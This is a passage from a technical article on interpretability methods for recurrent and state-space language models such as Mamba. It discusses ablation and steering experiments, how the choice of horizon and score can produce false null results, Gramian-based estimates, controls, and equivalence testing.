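Sen Sharma and colleagues gave Mamba-2.8b the prompt "Michael Jordan professionally played", whose answer is basketball, and a version about Pelé, whose answer is soccer. They copied an activation from the Jordan run into the Pelé run and measured how much of the original probability of "basketball" returned at the end of the prompt. Across 400 facts, copying early- and middle-layer activations at the last token of the subject's name had a strong effect. Copying at the last token of the prompt had little effect up to layer 46 and restored the full probability in later layers.

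A score taken at "Jordan" could not have shown this, because the model is predicting the word after the name, and the choice between the two sports comes two words later. The experiment changed token activations rather than the recurrent state itself, but the information still had to pass through the recurrent layers to reach the final token, since Mamba has no attention.

A separate test on 700 facts blocked individual tokens by replacing their input to the convolution and recurrence with an average value, across ten neighboring layers at a time. Blocking tokens outside the subject's name lowered the probability of the answer by up to 50 percent. Blocking only the last token of the name in very early layers had a weak effect because later layers could compensate. The other tokens of the name may also limit the effect, since "Eiffel" identifies the tower better than "Tower" does. These weak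 effects come from compensation or remaining copies of the information, so scoring a later output would not reveal a larger effect.

Endy and colleagues used a narrower intervention. A Mamba layer's output at one token is a sum of contributions from that token and all earlier ones, each passed forward by the state and weighted by the readout. In nine consecutive layers, they zeroed a chosen token's contribution to the output at the last token. This leaves the hidden state unchanged, so the chosen token can still affect the outputs at the tokens in between. On 672 facts that all the main models answered correctly, removing the subject's contribution in the later middle layers consistently lowered the probability of the answer.

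Cutting fewer layers had a smaller effect. Endy and colleagues warn that cutting too small a window of layers may show little or no effect, because the information can pass through several neighboring layers. A null result for one layer therefore doesn't show that the layer carries no information.

They also split each layer's features into thirds by decay rate. Cutting only the slowest third had nearly the same effect as cutting all the features, while cutting the fastest third had little or no effect. This matches what the decay rates predict for long lags.

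But the null result for fast features applies only to their effect on the last token. The experiment doesn't establish Endy and colleagues' suggestion that such features can often be pruned safely, because it left their effects on nearer tokens intact. Here, scoring only a late output could produce a false null by missing a short-lived effect.

In Mamba-1 and a related model, Falcon-Mamba, removing the last token's contribution to its own output (lag 0) in the late layers raised the probability of the correct answer. In Mamba-1, removing it in the last nine layers brought that probability close to 1, whatever it had been before. Endy and colleagues leave the reason open. In these layers, the last token's contribution apparently worked against the answer, while the subject's earlier contribution supported it.

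### Zeroing and steering activations

In layer 20 of a 24-layer Mamba model with 130 million parameters, Mohan and colleagues zeroed 668 of the 768 activation subspaces one at a time and measured how often the model's top next-token prediction was correct. Accuracy fell by more than 2 percent for 435 subspaces, stayed within 2 percent of the baseline for 155, and rose by more than 2 percent for the remaining 78.

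Whether next-token accuracy measures only the immediate effect of an ablation depends on which token positions are ablated. The steering in this study acted at every position. If the ablations did too, each prediction also reflected ablations at earlier tokens, whose effects the layers above could carry forward. The "neutral" label for the 155 subspaces would then be based on delayed effects as well as immediate (lag-0) ones.

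An average can still hide a rare effect. Suppose correct predictions depend on a subspace at only one token in a hundred. With a baseline accuracy of 47 percent, losing every correct prediction at those tokens would lower the average by less than half a percentage point, and the subspace would count as neutral.

Mohan and colleagues amplified even the neutral subspaces, multiplying them by 2 and the 435 more important ones by 5, and report an average improvement of 8.27 percent across seven models and six benchmarks. Their ablation results are hard to reconcile, however. In another table, ablating the group that contains the neutral subspaces raised accuracy from 63.5 to 78 percent, even though most of these subspaces lowered accuracy when zeroed individually. The labels are therefore weak evidence about what any one subspace does.

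Paulo and colleagues added vectors instead of removing directions, so their null results cannot be explained by the directions being inactive. They computed each vector as the average difference between activations for answers that showed a behavior and answers that did not. On two-choice questions, adding these vectors to Mamba's activations changed the probability of a behavior by at most 0.15, and sycophancy and refusal barely changed. Sycophancy also changed very little in a transformer of similar size, so recurrence is probably not the reason for that null result.

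The score in this test was the probability of an answer letter. A steered model could choose the same letter as an unsteered one and still behave differently in a longer reply. Paulo and colleagues examined longer text in their story examples. They added a vector to the state of RWKV-v5 once, just before the model began its story about dogs. A vector that contrasted French with English led to a story in French, and one that contrasted hate with love led to a story about sullen, unwelcoming dogs.

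The stories include delayed effects but don't show that the vector itself persisted in the state, because once the model has written a few French words, those words become its next inputs and make more French likely. The stories are also selected examples, with no success rate given.

### Nulls that a longer horizon does not explain

Wang and Reid removed lens directions from Mamba-2's state without changing any of 37 correct answers. They chose up to ten directions at each token based on what the state contained there, so the directions were active. They also scored the answer at the end of the prompt, which gave delayed effects from earlier tokens time to appear. The null result is more likely to have occurred because the directions had no path to the answer or because other components compensated, such as the residual stream, which may also contain the same concept. The score could also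 hide an effect, because an answer can remain correct while its probability falls.

The form of an edit can matter as much as its location. In another test, Wang and Reid edited both the state and the residual stream to replace one concept with another, then checked whether the new word was among the model's top five predictions. In Mamba-2, a formula that exchanges the two concepts' coordinates succeeded in 114 of 335 trials. A formula that always pushes toward the new concept, whatever the sign of the old concept's coordinate, succeeded in 333. They caution that when one edit fails to reach a threshold, the representation may still be accessible to another edit.

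More editing doesn't always help. On two-step questions in Mamba-3, pushing the state alone toward a new concept produced the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, but pushing the state and the residual stream together never did.

### How often does the error occur?

No published study appears to have measured how often immediate scoring misses real effects in trained models. Such a study would repeat the same ablations and count how many with no effect at lag 0 have one later. Wang and Reid come closest with their two state lenses, one of which leaves out the routes through later states, but they compare how well the lenses recover concepts, not how many effects a short horizon misses. The figure of 63 false nulls in 64 ablations is derived for one choice of directions and does not estimate an error rate.

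Individual experiments show that a false null result can occur in trained networks. *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (2026) describes a recurrent network that repeats a sequence a given number of times and then stops. A linear map was fitted to pairs of states from runs whose repeat counts differed by one. Applying this map to the state at the boundary between two copies makes the network stop one copy earlier.

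Suppose the sequence has ten symbols and three copies remain. If the edit works as intended, the network emits the same 20 symbols as before, and the first difference comes at lag 20, where it stops instead of starting the third copy. A researcher who checked only the next symbol would find no effect. The symbol probabilities might shift slightly before lag 20. The map also acts on the complete state, so the result doesn't isolate a direction that stores only the count.

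### The case for immediate scoring

Scoring the immediate output isolates the direct effect of a perturbation. The model computes the output at lag 0 from the perturbed state before any further update, so a change in a layer's output must come through that layer's current readout. A change 20 steps later may have passed through many updates and several other layers, which makes it harder to tell what the readout uses now.

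Later inputs also complicate a delayed score. If a model reads a memory cell only after a cue, the average effect depends as much on the choice of test texts as on the cell. In free-running generation, later outputs may also differ because the text has changed. Teacher forcing prevents this, but only by giving the perturbed model tokens it might not have produced. None of these problems affects the output at lag 0.

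Scoring many outputs also creates more chances for a false positive. If a researcher tests 20 lags and each test has an independent 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 64 percent. In a large nonlinear model, most perturbations probably change some later output by a tiny amount, so finding an effect somewhere may be weak evidence of what the model uses.

Late scores can miss real effects too, such as the large but short-lived output jumps in the oblique networks of Schuessler and colleagues.

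These arguments support immediate scoring for claims about the present output. In the motor-cortex model of Kao and colleagues, the starting states produce no torque at lag 0. This finding is correct and useful, and becomes a false null only if a researcher concludes that those states have no effect on the reach that follows.

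## How should the horizon and the score be chosen?

To test whether a hidden-state direction affects later outputs, a researcher must choose how many outputs to record (the horizon), which tokens the model reads in the meantime, and how to combine the recorded differences into one score. It is best to make these choices before seeing any results, because someone who tries several horizons and scores afterward can often find one that shows an effect and another that shows none.

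### A procedure for measuring delayed effects

For one text and one starting step, the measurement goes as follows:

1. Run the model up to that step and copy everything it carries forward. In a Mamba model this includes the last few tokens held by a short convolution, and in a hybrid it includes the attention cache.
2. Add δ to the hidden state in one copy and leave the other copy alone.
3. Feed both copies the same tokens and record the difference between their outputs at every lag from 0 to k−1.
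4. Repeat with other texts, starting steps and sizes of δ, including −δ and zero.

The run with δ = 0 should reproduce the original outputs exactly, so any difference is measurement error. Comparing the effects of δ and −δ tests for nonlinearity, because in a linear model they are exact opposites.

The right size of δ depends on the question. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) describes a test with random perturbations one ten-thousandth of the state's length. Over 16 steps, the median perturbation shrank to about 1 percent of its original size in two groups of runs and grew about 4,500-fold in a third. Perturbations this small show how the model responds close to its normal run, but they require 32-bit numbers because bfloat16 would round most of the perturbation away. The test also measures growth in the state, which may never reach the output.

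Large perturbations can reveal tipping points like the one in the tanh switch. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026) shifted the state of a memory network early in a delay, using 12 signed sizes at each of three moments. With two task conditions, that makes 72 trials per direction.

Another design removes the immediate effect. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) silenced a neuron's signals to the other neurons but left its connection to the output layer intact. Any change in the output must then have passed through the recurrent connections. However, the silencing lasted the whole trial, so the result doesn't show how long the effect took to reach the output.

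### Teacher forcing or free-running generation?

Teacher forcing measures how a change in the state affects the model's predictions on a given text, while free-running generation measures how it affects the text the model generates, including any effect that changes in that text have on later text.

Teacher forcing and free running give the same answer when the score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the texts are sampled from the unperturbed model. The KL divergence compares two predictions by averaging the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they give to each possible next token. Suppose both copies of the model read each sampled text, and the researcher adds up the KL divergences from the unperturbed to the perturbed prediction over k lags. Averaged over many texts, this sum equals the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole continuations of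 k tokens. This average therefore measures how easily an observer could tell the two models apart when they run freely. The equality doesn't hold for a fixed text that someone else wrote.

The sum doesn't show what changes in the text. Seeing that requires letting the model run freely, and both runs should then use the same random numbers so that they don't diverge by chance alone. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) does this for networks driven by noise, starting the ablated and unperturbed runs from the same state and giving them identical noise for 60 steps.

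Once the two texts differ, comparing them token by token means little, because tokens at the same position may belong to different sentences. *Chaos in reason* (2026) instead converts each sentence to a vector that represents its meaning and compares the vectors.

A free-running experiment on Llama-3.1-70B, a transformer, shows that an immediate measurement can predict later behavior poorly. In *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs*, Johnson, Huo and Li (2026) steered the model along a hidden direction associated with repetitive text and along four directions perpendicular to it. Across 36 combinations of direction, strength and sampling temperature, the change in repetition had a correlation of 0.842 with the later change along the first direction but only 0.199 with the immediate change. But the repetition may have partly caused the later change, because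 the altered text had already been fed back into the model. The steering also continued at every step, so the experiment doesn't measure how long the effect of a single perturbation lasts.

The researcher can separate the two routes with one more run, in which the unperturbed copy is fed the text from the perturbed run. If the two copies then make the same later predictions, the text alone accounts for the remaining effect. If the predictions still differ, the state also carries part of it.

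### Finding the observable directions without building O_k

The paired runs above are enough to test one chosen direction. Finding all the directions that affect later outputs takes more work. A Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters has about 25 million numbers in its recurrent state, based on the layer sizes in *GHOST* (Menezes and Kyrillidis, 2026), so its observability Gramian would fill about 2,500 terabytes.

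Computing the empirical Gramian requires only running the model. The researcher runs it once with ε added to one cell and once with ε subtracted from that cell. The difference between the two sets of outputs, divided by 2ε, estimates one column of O_k. After doing this for all n cells, the researcher multiplies the resulting matrix by its transpose to get Q_k. In a linear model, the result is exact for any ε.

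Kazma and Taha (2024), in *Observability for Nonlinear Systems*, note that computing the Gramian from perturbed simulations takes 2n runs for a state of dimension n, which would be about 50 million for the Mamba-2 model. They instead multiply the Jacobians along a single run. This gives the same Gramian in the limit of small perturbations, but it requires smooth functions, and each multiplication involves n × n matrices. They state their results for systems without inputs, but the calculation also works for a recurrent model with fixed inputs.

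The size of ε matters in a nonlinear model. *Optimal PMU Placement for Power System Dynamic State Estimation* (2014) uses the empirical Gramian to choose sensor locations in power grids and defines it over a set of perturbation sizes and directions. *emgr* (2016) describes averaging over inputs and starting states near a chosen operating point. Such an average can detect an effect that a derivative would miss because the effect begins only above a threshold.

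Automatic differentiation can multiply by O_k without storing it. Forward mode (a Jacobian-vector product) computes O_k δ. Reverse mode (a vector-Jacobian product) computes O_kᵀw, which measures how sensitive the sum of outputs, weighted by w, is to each cell. Using O_k δ as w gives Q_k δ. Repeating both steps on the result, rescaled each time, normally leads to the direction with the largest total effect.

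Applying the backward product to random probe vectors w approximates the whole Gramian. If each entry of w is +1 or −1 at random and g = O_kᵀw, then the average of ggᵀ over many probes approaches Q_k, so the average of (gᵀδ)² estimates the total effect of δ. With 200 probes, the typical error is at most about 10 percent for any direction chosen independently of the probes, and the same 200 gradients can be reused for all such directions. Independence matters because, with fewer probes than cells, some directions are perpendicular to every gradient, and their estimated effect is zero even if they affect the output.

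| Method | Result for one text | Cost with n cells |
|---|---|---|
| Paired runs | actual effect of one δ at every lag | one extra run |
| Jacobian-vector product | first-order effect of one δ at every lag | about one or two extra runs |
| Vector-Jacobian product | sensitivity of one weighted sum of outputs to all cells | one backward pass |
| r random probes | approximate total effect of any δ | r backward passes |
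| Empirical Gramian | total effect of every δ, exact if the model is linear | 2n runs |

Backward passes also need memory to store intermediate results from the whole run. Menezes and Kyrillidis report that a gradient-based pruning method used 45 gigabytes on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, while their method, which needs only forward passes, used 15.

For single cells in a diagonal layer, total effects can be computed faster with a backward recursion like that of Mabrok and Zafari, but with squared terms. At each step, a cell's total effect is its squared readout weight plus the square of its next decay factor times its total effect one step later. This is exact for the layer's own output on that text, but it doesn't cover directions that mix cells.

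### From layers to time steps

Two recent papers build Gramians across the layers of feedforward networks, which keep no state between inputs. Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, stacks the neurons of all hidden layers into one state, sets A to zero and uses CᵀC as the observability Gramian. Since C contains only the connections from the last hidden layer to the output, every neuron in earlier layers has zero observability.

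This is the same as using a horizon of 1, but across layers instead of time steps, and it produces the same kind of false null. In Moon's first example, a network with two hidden layers of two neurons, the squared sensitivities are 0 and 0 for the first layer and 0.474 and 0.192 for the second. Including the connections between the layers, which can be worked out from the published numbers, raises the first layer's values to about 0.07 and 0.14. Moon's overall importance score ranks a first-layer neuron highest, but it does so because the input strongly drives that neuron.

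*Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests* (Hamadouche and Hussain, 2026) avoids this problem by differentiating the final output with respect to each layer. Its Gramian is the average of JᵀJ over 256 or 512 inputs, where J is the Jacobian for one input. In a digit classifier with four 256-neuron layers, 99.99 percent of the output's sensitivity lay in 218, 218, 215 and 10 directions, from the first layer to the last. The last layer has only 10 because the classifier has ten outputs and that layer's Jacobian is the same for every image. In earlier layers the Jacobian varies between images, so the average covers more directions than any single image does.

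Unlike a feedforward network with one output, a recurrent model has an output at every step. To apply the method over time, the researcher computes a separate Jacobian from the perturbed state to the output at each lag, sums JᵀJ over the lags within each run, and then averages over texts. Islam and Bhadani (2026), in *Control-Theoretic View of Neural ODEs*, compute a Gramian over time for a learned model of an electrical circuit and find that it has full rank along every run they tested.

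For Mamba-2, where each head's transition is a single decay factor a_t, the Gramian at step t is

C_tᵀC_t + a_(t+1)² C_(t+1)ᵀC_(t+1) + (a_(t+1) a_(t+2))² C_(t+2)ᵀC_(t+2) + ...

Menezes and Kyrillidis keep only the first term and argue that later ones matter less because of the decay. But if each step keeps 95 percent of the state and the readouts are equally long, the first term makes up only about 10 percent of the total. The shortcut still suits their purpose of permanently pruning a cell. Pruning removes the cell at every step, and in Mamba-2 no cell feeds another within a layer, so each output loses exactly what that cell would have contributed at that step. Adding up the immediate effects at all steps therefore covers the whole text. The shortcut would not work for an ablation at a single step or for a layer that mixes cells.

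*Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression* (Shang, Cao and Han, 2026) averages CᵀC over 4,096 tokens and keeps the entries that link different cells. If the decay factor were the same at every token, this average would be proportional to the full Gramian averaged over starting steps. The average therefore describes which directions the layer reads in general, but not which ones it will read after a particular token. The calculation would also have to include the rotations in Mamba-3 or the key updates in a Gated DeltaNet layer.

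### How much can lie beyond the horizon?

If A is normal, one step multiplies the length of a perturbation by at most ρ, the largest eigenvalue magnitude. The squared output change at lag j is then at most ‖C‖²‖δ‖²ρ^(2j), where ‖C‖ is the greatest factor by which C can lengthen a vector. If ρ is below 1, adding these limits from lag k onward gives a bound on everything that a horizon of k misses:

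‖C‖²‖δ‖²ρ^(2k) / (1 − ρ²)

In the two-mode example, ρ is 0.9, ‖C‖² is 2, and the perturbation δ = (1, −1) has ‖δ‖² = 2 and a total effect of 2.96. The bound falls below 1 percent of that total at a horizon of 32, where it is 0.025, while the actual remainder does so at a horizon of 25. The bound overestimates the remainder because it assumes the whole perturbation lies in the slower mode and points along the readout.

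Measuring the difference between the two states after k steps gives a tighter bound, because the squared length of that difference can replace ‖δ‖²ρ^(2k) in the formula. This shortens the necessary horizon from 32 to 28 in this example. If A and C are fully known, the Gramian gives the remainder exactly.

The bound fails for non-normal matrices because their perturbations can grow before they decay. For the matrix with rows (0.9, 2) and (0, 0.5), with the output read from cell 1, a unit change to cell 2 has a bound of 0.006 on the remainder after 32 steps, but the actual remainder is 0.155, about 25 times as much. In a shift register, ρ is zero, so the bound is zero after lag 0, even though a change to cell 5 reaches the output at lag 4.

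If A has a full set of eigenvectors, multiplying the bound by the squared condition number of the eigenvector matrix makes it valid again. The condition number measures how close the eigenvectors are to lying in a lower-dimensional space. In this example its square is 102, so the corrected bound is 0.63, four times the true value. The shift register has too few eigenvectors for this correction.

An input-dependent model has no single A from which to take ρ. A bound would still hold if every possible token shrank all perturbations by at least some fixed factor and no readout exceeded a fixed size. But a Mamba layer's step size can be so close to zero that the layer keeps nearly the whole state, so the guaranteed factor is close to 1 and the bound is useless. The researcher can calculate the decay only on text the model has already read.

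A plateau in the measured effect does not bound the effect at later tokens. If the model reads a cell only after a cue, the total effect stays at zero until the cue arrives. In such models, the horizon should be chosen based on the task. If the model needs the stored information 40 tokens after the intervention, the horizon must be at least 41, and the test texts must contain the cue.

### Comparing the scores

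Keeping the difference at every lag is useful because different summaries of the same differences can give conflicting results, as three simple effects over 50 lags show.

| Effect on the output | At lag 0 | Average size | Sum of squares | Maximum | At a cue at lag 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at lag 15 only | 0 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 at lag 0 only | 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 at every lag | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

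Averaging over 50 lags divides a one-lag effect by 50, so the small, steady effect in the last row has an average five times as large as the others. The average, the sum of squares and the maximum are the same for the first two effects, although one is purely delayed and the other purely immediate.

An average score can hide large differences in how well a trained model recalls information. Perplexity, a standard score for language models, depends on the average prediction error over all tokens. In compression experiments, Shang and colleagues divided a fixed amount of state among Mamba-2's layers in different ways. Two divisions that differed by 2 percent in perplexity could differ sixfold in how often the model recalled a five-digit number from its context. Few tokens in ordinary text require that kind of recall, so losing it hardly affects the average.

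The sum of squares suits comparisons between directions, since it is what the Gramian measures. Like the sum of squares, summed KL divergence falls to about a quarter when a small perturbation is halved. A difference in logits only halves, and its sign shows whether the perturbation made a particular token more or less likely.

Taking the maximum over lags preserves a brief effect at an unknown lag, but it also picks out the largest chance fluctuation. To keep the risk of any false positive across 50 lags at or below 5 percent, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each lag to 0.1 percent. A test against random perturbations needs at least 999 of them to reach that threshold.

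A method that needs less computation is to take the maximum over lags for each random perturbation as well as for the tested direction. Comparing these maxima accounts for the search over lags. With 19 random perturbations, the tested direction is significant at the 5 percent level if its maximum exceeds all of theirs.

If a hypothesis is about a particular later event, scoring that event avoids the search. In the memory network described above, a trial counted as flipped if its average output over the last 50 steps was close to the normal output for the opposite choice. "Close" meant within a quarter of the distance between the two normal outputs, so a perturbation that moved the output halfway counted as having no effect. A success-or-failure score is easy to interpret, but it should accompany a continuous score such as the answer's logit.

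The relevant event can also be a change in how quickly behavior settles. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) studies recurrent networks that control an agent. Their behavior normally settled after about 250 steps, but it settled after about 50 when they started from the hidden state of a run that had already settled.

### Random controls

A control perturbation shows whether an effect depends on the chosen direction or would follow from any disturbance of the same size. Ablating a random direction is usually not a fair control because the change may differ in size. For example, if a 64-dimensional state's component along v is half as long as the state, ablating v makes a change four times as large as ablating a typical random direction. The control should instead add a random vector of the same length as δ, at the same step and on the same text.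 If v lies in the null space of the readout, the random vectors should too, because otherwise they would have immediate effects that v can't have.

Even a random vector of the same length as δ may push the state somewhere it never goes in normal use. Shang and colleagues found that the median head of a trained Mamba-2 model had 87 to 93 percent of its state's squared length in one direction. A second control avoids this problem by using the difference between the model's states on two unrelated texts, rescaled to the length of δ.

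In the study of recurrent policies, randomizing the dimensions thought to carry the solution returned the settling time to about 250 steps. As a control, randomizing all the other dimensions left it at about 50 steps, so the first result wasn't due to general damage. This control also tests whether the chosen dimensions are sufficient.

To support a null result, the researcher also needs a positive control, a perturbation with a known delayed effect. If the procedure misses that effect, it could miss others too.

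### Testing for the absence of an effect

A result may not be statistically significant simply because the experiment was too small. Researchers can use an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. The researcher first sets a margin, such as 0.05 logits, and then calculates a 90 percent confidence interval for the average effect. If the whole interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05, the researcher can conclude at the 5 percent significance level that the average effect is smaller than the margin.

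Suppose an ablation changes the answer's logit by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between texts. With 20 texts, the interval runs from −0.11 to 0.13, so the effect is not statistically significant, but an effect of 0.1 can't be ruled out. With 200 texts, the interval runs from −0.025 to 0.045, which is within the margin. But 200 texts are still too few to rely on, because the interval for a direction with no average effect would fall within the margin only about half the time. With 400 texts, it would do so 91 percent of the time.

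We can claim equivalence over a whole horizon only if the effect passes the equivalence test at every lag. This needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because a false claim would mean that a lag with a non-negligible effect had passed, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. Requiring every lag to pass does raise the risk of failing to show equivalence when the effect is negligible throughout.

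An average can hide effects on a few texts, so it also helps to count the texts on which the effect exceeds the margin at any lag. If a random sample of 200 texts contains none, the true proportion of such texts is below 1.5 percent with 95 percent confidence.

### How to word a null claim

"Direction v has no effect" claims more than any finite experiment can support. A better report of an ablation, with invented numbers, would read:

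> We removed direction v from the state of layer 20 at the last token of the name, in 400 prompts that ask about that person. With the original text as fixed input, the average logit of the correct next token changed by less than 0.05 at every lag from 0 to 49 (90 percent confidence intervals). Every prompt asked its question within those 50 tokens. The removed component averaged 30 percent of the state's length. Random changes of the same length shifted the logit by up to 0.4, and our positive control shifted it by 1.2 at lag 22. We did not test later lags, other kinds of prompts or free-running generation.

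The margin of 0.05 is easier to judge against the 0.4 logit shift from the random changes. If the random changes had shifted the logit by only 0.03, they would have passed the same test, and the result would not show that v differs from any other direction. If the interval at lag 15 had reached 0.07, the claim would need either a margin above 0.07 or an explicit exclusion of that lag.
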